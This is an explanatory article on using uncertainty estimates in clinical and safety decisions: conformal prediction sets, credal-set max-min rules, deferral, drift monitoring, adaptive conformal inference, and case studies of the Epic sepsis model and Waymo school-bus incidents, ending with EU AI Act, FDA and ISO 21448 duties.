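Suppose the hospital discharges patients whose forecast is below a cutoff. It counts a loss of 1 for each discharged patient with a severe form of the condition and 0.2 for each with a mild form. With 499 calibration patients and a limit of 0.02, the total loss can be at most 9, for example from five severe cases and twenty mild ones. The earlier limit on a language model's wrong answers is the special case in which every loss is 0 or 1. Kiyani and colleagues object that such methods don't specify which action to take for a given prediction set. The hospital could meet the limit by discharging nobody.

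### Caution about ignorance alone

A prediction set makes the doctor cautious about chance as well as ignorance, because a 90% set includes both outcomes even when the risk is known to be exactly 15%. Applying max-min to a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, makes the doctor cautious only about ignorance. For each action, the doctor computes the expected utility under every distribution in the set, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

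Suppose two groups of patients both have an estimated risk of 15%. Thousands of records support the figure for one group, while the risk in the other could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

| Group | Expected utility | Max-min over the credal set | Max-min over a 90% prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk known to be 15% | Discharge | Discharge | Observe |
| Risk between 5% and 25% | Discharge | Observe | Observe |

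In the second group, discharging could be worth as little as 75 points, while observing is worth at least 77.5, so the credal rule recommends observing. Only this rule treats the groups differently, which makes it the more natural form of caution for someone whose main worry is scarce data. At Hospital A, where the credal set for the over-80s runs from 0.25 to 0.42, the rule again recommends observing, with an expected utility of at least 75.8.

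Simeone proves that if the credal set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected utility falls below the guaranteed level with probability at most δ. By contrast, an estimate based directly on past frequencies is too high about half the time. With one simple bound, a 90% confidence set includes risks within 0.43 of the observed rate after 10 patients and within 0.043 after 1,000. Observing is then worth at least 72.7 points for the over-80s and 76.6 for the under-80s.

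Randomising can improve the worst case further. If the hospital knew nothing about a group's risk, observing everyone would guarantee 70 points, while treating a random quarter of the group and observing the rest would guarantee an average of 75. But identical patients would then get different care. Simeone notes that robust decisions can conflict with consistent ones in this way.

### Handing the case to someone else

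*Selective prediction* lets a model abstain when its confidence is low. It only makes sense as part of a decision if we account for what happens after the model abstains. Simeone suggests giving abstention either a fixed penalty or the utility of the action that the next decision-maker eventually takes.

Suppose Hospital B can refer an 85-year-old with a 33% risk to a specialist, who is equally accurate for patients with and without the condition. The hospital could use the specialist's opinion to update the risk and then choose the best action, or it could let the specialist take over, treating patients who seem ill and discharging the others. The figures are gains compared with observing every patient, before subtracting the cost of the specialist's time.

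| Specialist's accuracy | Gain if the hospital combines the opinion with the forecast | Gain if the specialist decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 0 | −2.7 |

At 60% accuracy, the specialist's opinion never moves the risk past either threshold, so it never changes the decision, and letting the specialist decide alone does harm. This is a realistic concern. Hullman and colleagues cite many studies in which people who had only the model's inputs did worse on average than statistical models when the test cases came from the same distribution as the training data. A doctor who can examine the patient may know something the model does not, but hospitals rarely measure whether this extra knowledge improves decisions.

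*Learning to defer* addresses the problem by estimating whether the model or the available doctor is more likely to be right about each case, so the model keeps a case it is unsure about if the doctor would probably do worse. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Babbar and colleagues combined learning to defer with conformal prediction, which improved people's performance and made the prediction sets smaller for cases that were not deferred. Learning to defer requires the doctors' past decisions on cases with known outcomes, and Hospital A has at most ten such decisions for patients over 80. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* itself proposes a way to choose among several experts without training a deferral model.

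If nobody better informed is available, the hospital can use a *safe action*, one whose utility is acceptable whatever the outcome. Observing is safe here because it is always worth at least 70 points. However, it scores 20 points less than acting with perfect knowledge would, and it requires a bed for every patient.

### Objections to acting on prediction sets

Worst-case rules can lower average utility. For a patient with a known 15% risk, discharge is worth 85 points on average, but the max-min rule with a 90% set recommends observation, which is worth 78.5. Raising α to 0.22 would move the discharge threshold close to the one that maximises expected utility, but the treatment threshold would then be 78% instead of 50%, so no single α sets both thresholds correctly. However, the method Kiyani and colleagues propose reduced average utility by less than 5% in the X-ray experiment. Whether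 that loss is acceptable depends on how much worse the avoided mistakes are than the utilities imply.

Average coverage is the more serious weakness. Suppose a hospital applies the averaged criterion with α = 0.10, and all its patients have a 30% risk. The criterion then favors discharging a third of them, chosen by any detail that varies among them, and observing the rest. Only 10% of all patients get less than their guaranteed utility, and the average guarantee rises from 70 to 80. But 30% of the discharged patients have the condition, and expected utility falls from 77 to 74.7.

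*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani et al., 2026) rules this out by requiring the guarantee to hold separately among the patients who get each action. This is harder than guaranteeing coverage for groups named in advance, because the prediction sets determine who gets which action. On the X-ray task, with α = 0.05, the paper's method was the only one tested that met the requirement for every action. It also made fewer critical mistakes, and its guaranteed utility was only slightly lower than that of risk-averse calibration.

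The sets with the new guarantee contained an average of 3.37 of the four possible labels, compared with 3.25 for risk-averse calibration. Both methods therefore excluded less than one label per set on average. The new guarantee still averages over everyone who gets the same action, so it can hold even if mistakes are common among the few patients over 80.

Hullman and colleagues raise a third objection, that a set omits the probabilities of the outcomes in it. Patients with risks of 15% and 60% both get a 90% set with two outcomes, but maximising expected utility means sending the first home and treating the second. A doctor who sees only the set might give each outcome a probability of one half, and treating and observing would then seem equally good, at 75 points. For the patient with a 15% risk, treatment is worth 64.5 points, 20.5 less than discharge. Hullman and colleagues also found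 applied papers that call conformal sets "personalized", a description that average coverage does not justify.

For a yes-or-no condition, the hospital can calibrate one probability and show it beside the prediction set. The usual argument for showing only the set is that a set with a guarantee is better than a probability without one, and that calibrating the probabilities of many classes takes an impractical amount of data. That argument is good when a model must choose among a thousand labels, but it has little force when there is only one probability to calibrate.

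### Experiments with people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial with members of the public, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Participants had to name objects photographed from awkward angles, identify emotions in online comments or classify names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set with about the same coverage. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels, depending on the task.

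In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed labels, so it helped to make the sets smaller when the model was more confident. People with conformal sets were not always faster than people without help. By design, participants did not see the model's probabilities, so the trial does not resolve Hullman's third objection. The test cases were also exchangeable with the calibration cases, and no task needed expert knowledge.

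*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports less favourable accuracy results for hard images from outside the training distribution, for which the prediction sets were large.

| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Conformal set | 51.1% |
| Model's top label | 40.9% |
| Model's top ten labels | 30.1% |

The conformal sets did much less harm than the fixed lists but did not help. The paper suggests withholding predictions when an unfamiliar image would need a large set. On easy unfamiliar images, people did better with the fixed lists, which also showed the model's confidence.

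Designers must also decide whether people may choose an answer outside the prediction set. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez in which people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that in the version without this restriction, people found the correct answer outside the set less often than they chose a wrong answer when the set contained the correct one. This supports the restriction less than it seems to, because some of those wrong answers may also have been in the set, and the restriction would not prevent people from choosing them.

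Requiring a doctor to choose from the set is risky under distribution shift, because she can't be right more often than the set contains the truth. In the earlier example of longer stays at Hospital B, coverage fell from 90% to 67%, so she could be right at most 67% of the time, even if she knew about the shortage of nursing homes.

### Which guarantees lapse under shift

The guarantees of risk-averse calibration, its per-action version and conformal risk control all require exchangeability. If only the mix of patients has changed, likelihood-ratio weights can restore average coverage, which also restores the max-min rule's average guarantee. The per-action guarantee needs its own correction, because a new mix of patients changes who gets which action. If p(y | x) has changed, all three guarantees no longer hold.

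Expected utility loses its justification when the forecasts are no longer calibrated, though the action it selects may still be reasonable. If the true rate among Hospital B's over-80s is 0.55, observing them yields 74.5 points, while treating them would have yielded 76.5 and discharging them 45. A credal set protects the hospital only if its range includes the new rate. A deferral policy can fail because the model has become less accurate or because the new doctors differ from those in its records.

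Observing guarantees 70 points even if the patients' risk changes, but only if the utilities stay the same. If Hospital B has too few nurses to notice when a patient deteriorates, observing someone with the condition may be worth much less than 70.

### From situation to rule

| Situation | Rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are calibrated for the patients concerned, and the utilities include severe harms | Maximise expected utility | Calibration in each important group |
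| The rate is poorly known and the decision can wait | Gather data if their value exceeds their cost | Whether any plausible result would change the action |
| The rate is poorly known and the decision cannot wait | Max-min over a credal set | Whether the range allows for the new population |
| Low-utility results must be rare | Max-min over a prediction set, with a guarantee for each action | Exchangeability and the size of the sets |
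| A rare mistake would be far worse than the others | Wang and Dobriban's rule, or conditional value at risk | The loss assigned to the worst mistake |
| A policy limits average harm | Conformal risk control | Whether the loss falls as caution increases |
| Someone better informed is available | Defer if the gain exceeds the cost | That person's accuracy on similar cases |
| The patient is outside the training support, or p(y \| x) may have changed | A safe action until new labelled cases arrive | Whether the action is still safe in the new setting |

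## Monitoring a deployed system and meeting legal duties

In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured the *AUC*, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

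The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only about one alert in eight was correct. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the discrepancy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. p(y | x) was different for the outcome that hospitals cared about. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% when it used only data recorded before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data recorded before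 they ordered a blood culture.

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to version 2, which Epic released in 2022 and which each hospital can tune on its own records. But more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that version 1 caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

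The 2026 study covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Locally tuned copies of version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so neither hospital could safely use the other's. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers their scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

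Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, but 0.62 when they judged each repeated score separately, with 24 false alerts for every true one. For patients over 69, the AUC per stay was 0.75, and about a third of those without sepsis triggered an alert. Wong and colleagues found no large differences by age beyond what the groups' sepsis rates would explain, but they tested tuned copies.

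### What a hospital can watch without outcomes

Some monitoring can start on the first day because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The hospital can check for *input drift*, a change over time in the mix of inputs. Suppose Hospital A expects about 10 of its next 1,000 patients to be over 80, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 30 arrive, the mix has almost certainly changed. For a model with many inputs, the hospital can train a classifier to distinguish recent patients from the training patients, the same method it would use to estimate weights for a known shift. These checks also catch faults in the data feed, such as a laboratory that starts reporting a result in different units.

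The hospital can also track the model's average uncertainty and its abstention rate. If the model abstains on everyone over 80, the same change would raise its abstention rate from 1% to 3%. But both measures work only if the uncertainty estimate responds to the change. In the air-quality test, the Gaussian process barely widened its intervals in winter, when coverage had already fallen.

Drift alarms can also be false or flag harmless changes. A hospital that tests 200 inputs separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect ten false alarms per check. A real change may be harmless if it brings in more patients of a kind the model handles well. And if patients stay longer because nursing homes are full, these signals may not change, so the alarms would miss it.

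### What needs outcomes

Only labelled outcomes can show whether coverage has held, whether errors have grown in a particular group, and whether uncertainty still tends to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Uncertainty can remain useful in this way even when accuracy falls. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to trace blood vessels in retinal photographs and applied it to two new collections. Accuracy, measured by overlap with the correct tracing, fell by 6.5 points, but the probability that a wrong pixel had higher uncertainty than a right one stayed above 83%. A hospital could therefore still use the uncertainty to choose what people should review. Temperature scaling did not improve that choice, consistent with the earlier results on abstention.

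Outcomes often arrive late, and the earliest ones can mislead. A week after admission, Hospital A knows the length of stay only for patients who have already left. Coverage among them may look excellent because the patients whose stays will exceed their predicted intervals are still in the hospital. The hospital should follow each week's admissions as a group and count a miss as soon as a stay exceeds the upper limit of its interval.

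The model can also influence its own labels. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The alert would then look correct even if the patient had no sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect less likely. Tuttle's team avoided the problem because doctors did not see the model's scores.

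### How many cases reveal a fall in coverage

Suppose a hospital wants to notice when coverage falls from 95% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. With independent cases, the usual approximation for the number needed is

n = [(1.645√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842√(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.95 − 0.85)]² ≈ 43.

The constants are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%. The normal approximation is slightly too optimistic because misses are few. Exact binomial probabilities give 52 cases, with an alarm at six or more misses. The chance of an alarm is then about 4% if coverage is still 95% and 81% if coverage has fallen to 85%.

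A hospital that ran this test on 52 new cases every month would have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 100 cases a month and an alarm at 12 misses, that chance drops to about 5%, and each month's test still has an 84% chance of catching the fall.

Each important group needs its own count. Hospital A would need about 5,200 admissions to collect 52 patients over 80. Pooling all patients is no substitute, because if coverage for the over-80s fell from 95% to zero, overall coverage would fall only to 94.05%, and detecting that drop would take about 3,400 cases. The hospital would do better to label every patient over 80 and only a sample of the rest.

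### Correcting the sets as outcomes arrive

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a system can adjust its prediction sets after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the error rate that the conformal procedure uses. If α is the target error rate and αₜ is the setting for case t, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the *step size*. A miss lowers the setting, which widens later sets, and a hit raises it slightly. With a 10% target, nine hits raise the setting as much as one miss lowers it.

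The table applies the method to the 19 calibration errors from the length-of-stay example, using a step size of 0.05 to make the changes visible.

| Patient | Setting αₜ | Interval either side of the prediction | Actual error | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 4.4 days | 3 days | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 4.4 days | 5 days (miss) | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 6.2 days | 7 days (miss) | 0.015 |
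| 4 | 0.015 | Infinite | 2 days | 0.020 |

The next six patients also get infinite intervals. The setting then reaches 0.05, and the interval returns to 6.2 days. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the intervals steadier but slower to adapt.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. Once the setting falls below zero, every set is infinite, so no further miss can occur and the setting must rise. The reverse happens above one. The setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates over T cases gives

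|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the right side is 19/T, so the error rate is within one percentage point of the target after 1,900 cases. With a step size of 0.005, the bound guarantees this only after 18,100 cases.

This guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. A method that gave nine patients in ten an infinite interval and the tenth an empty one would also satisfy it. A method whose intervals missed the true value for every patient over 80 at Hospital A would satisfy it too, if they covered the true value for enough of the other patients.

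Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and coverage stayed close to 90% for all of them. A version that also recomputed its intervals every day but kept the error-rate setting at 10% failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Stock prices suit the method because each outcome is known within a day. If a hospital admits 20 patients a day and learns their outcomes after 30 days, it makes 600 predictions before the first correction. The average still converges, but the delay can add as much as 600/T to the bound, and those 600 patients do not benefit from the correction.

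The update is less suited to rare disasters. It treats a fatal miss like any other, and widening the next patient's set doesn't help the one who died. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, the sets could miss every case and the average would barely change.

Later versions mostly address the choice of step size. Gibbs and Candès's *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs copies of the method with different step sizes and favours those that have recently done well. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists several other successors. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) combine learners that start at different times, to keep coverage close to the target over both short and long periods. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) borrow from control engineering and can add a forecast of coming errors. Their 2024 method shrinks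 the step over time so that the threshold can settle. All these methods still learn from past outcomes, so late labels and rare disasters remain a problem.

### When an alarm sounds

The hospital should decide before launch who may restrict the model and which results require them to do so. When an alarm goes off, those people should stop using the model's forecasts for the affected group, or for all patients if they can't tell which group is affected. Those patients then go to a doctor or get the safe action, if it is still safe.

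Passing cases to a person works only if that person can judge them well. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to the preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, though there was no crash.

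The next step is to find the cause and collect labels from the affected group. A broken data feed needs repair, and a changed mix of patients may need only new weights. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the hospital needs new outcomes from patients it picks at random within the group, not only from those doctors chose to test. With 19 cases, the hospital can build a finite 95% prediction set, and with 59 it can have 95% confidence that the set's coverage is at least 95%.

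Recalibrating the model on those cases may be enough if its wrong predictions still tend to have higher uncertainty than its correct ones. If they no longer do, or if the predictions have become too inaccurate to be useful, the model needs retraining. Either way, before relying on the repaired version, the hospital should test it on later patients without using its predictions in their care.

Waymo's experience shows why that test matters. The company updated its software on 17 November 2025 after incidents with school buses, and it announced a recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US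 road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix.

The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Outsiders cannot calculate whether the failure rate rose or fell without knowing how many school buses the cars met before and after the update. Establishing such a rate also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a car fails at fewer than one bus in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure.

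### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act to delay them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, which can include medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

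Article 15 of the Act requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and its developer must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. For Hospital A's model, these would probably include the shortage of patients over 80 in its training data. Article 10 requires the developer to use sufficiently representative data and attend to gaps in them.

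Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses the system to monitor it according to the instructions. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that developers of AI-enabled device software report performance for relevant patient groups, explain the device's limitations and plan how to monitor it after release. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but developers who seek approval have good reason to follow it. Separate guidance from December 2024 explains how a developer can get advance authorisation for specified changes, such as retraining on new data, along with the tests that each new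 version must pass. The developer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a perception system misreading an unusual scene. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can justify the remaining risk. The standard also calls for monitoring after deployment, since traffic will produce scenarios that no test included. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

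None of these texts imposes a general requirement to quantify the uncertainty of individual predictions. Developers often report a confidence interval around a device's average accuracy, which describes how precisely a study measured that average. The interval can be narrow even when the model's prediction for an 85-year-old is little better than a guess.

A developer could declare interval coverage as one of its accuracy metrics under Article 15, but the figure would mean little without a breakdown by group.
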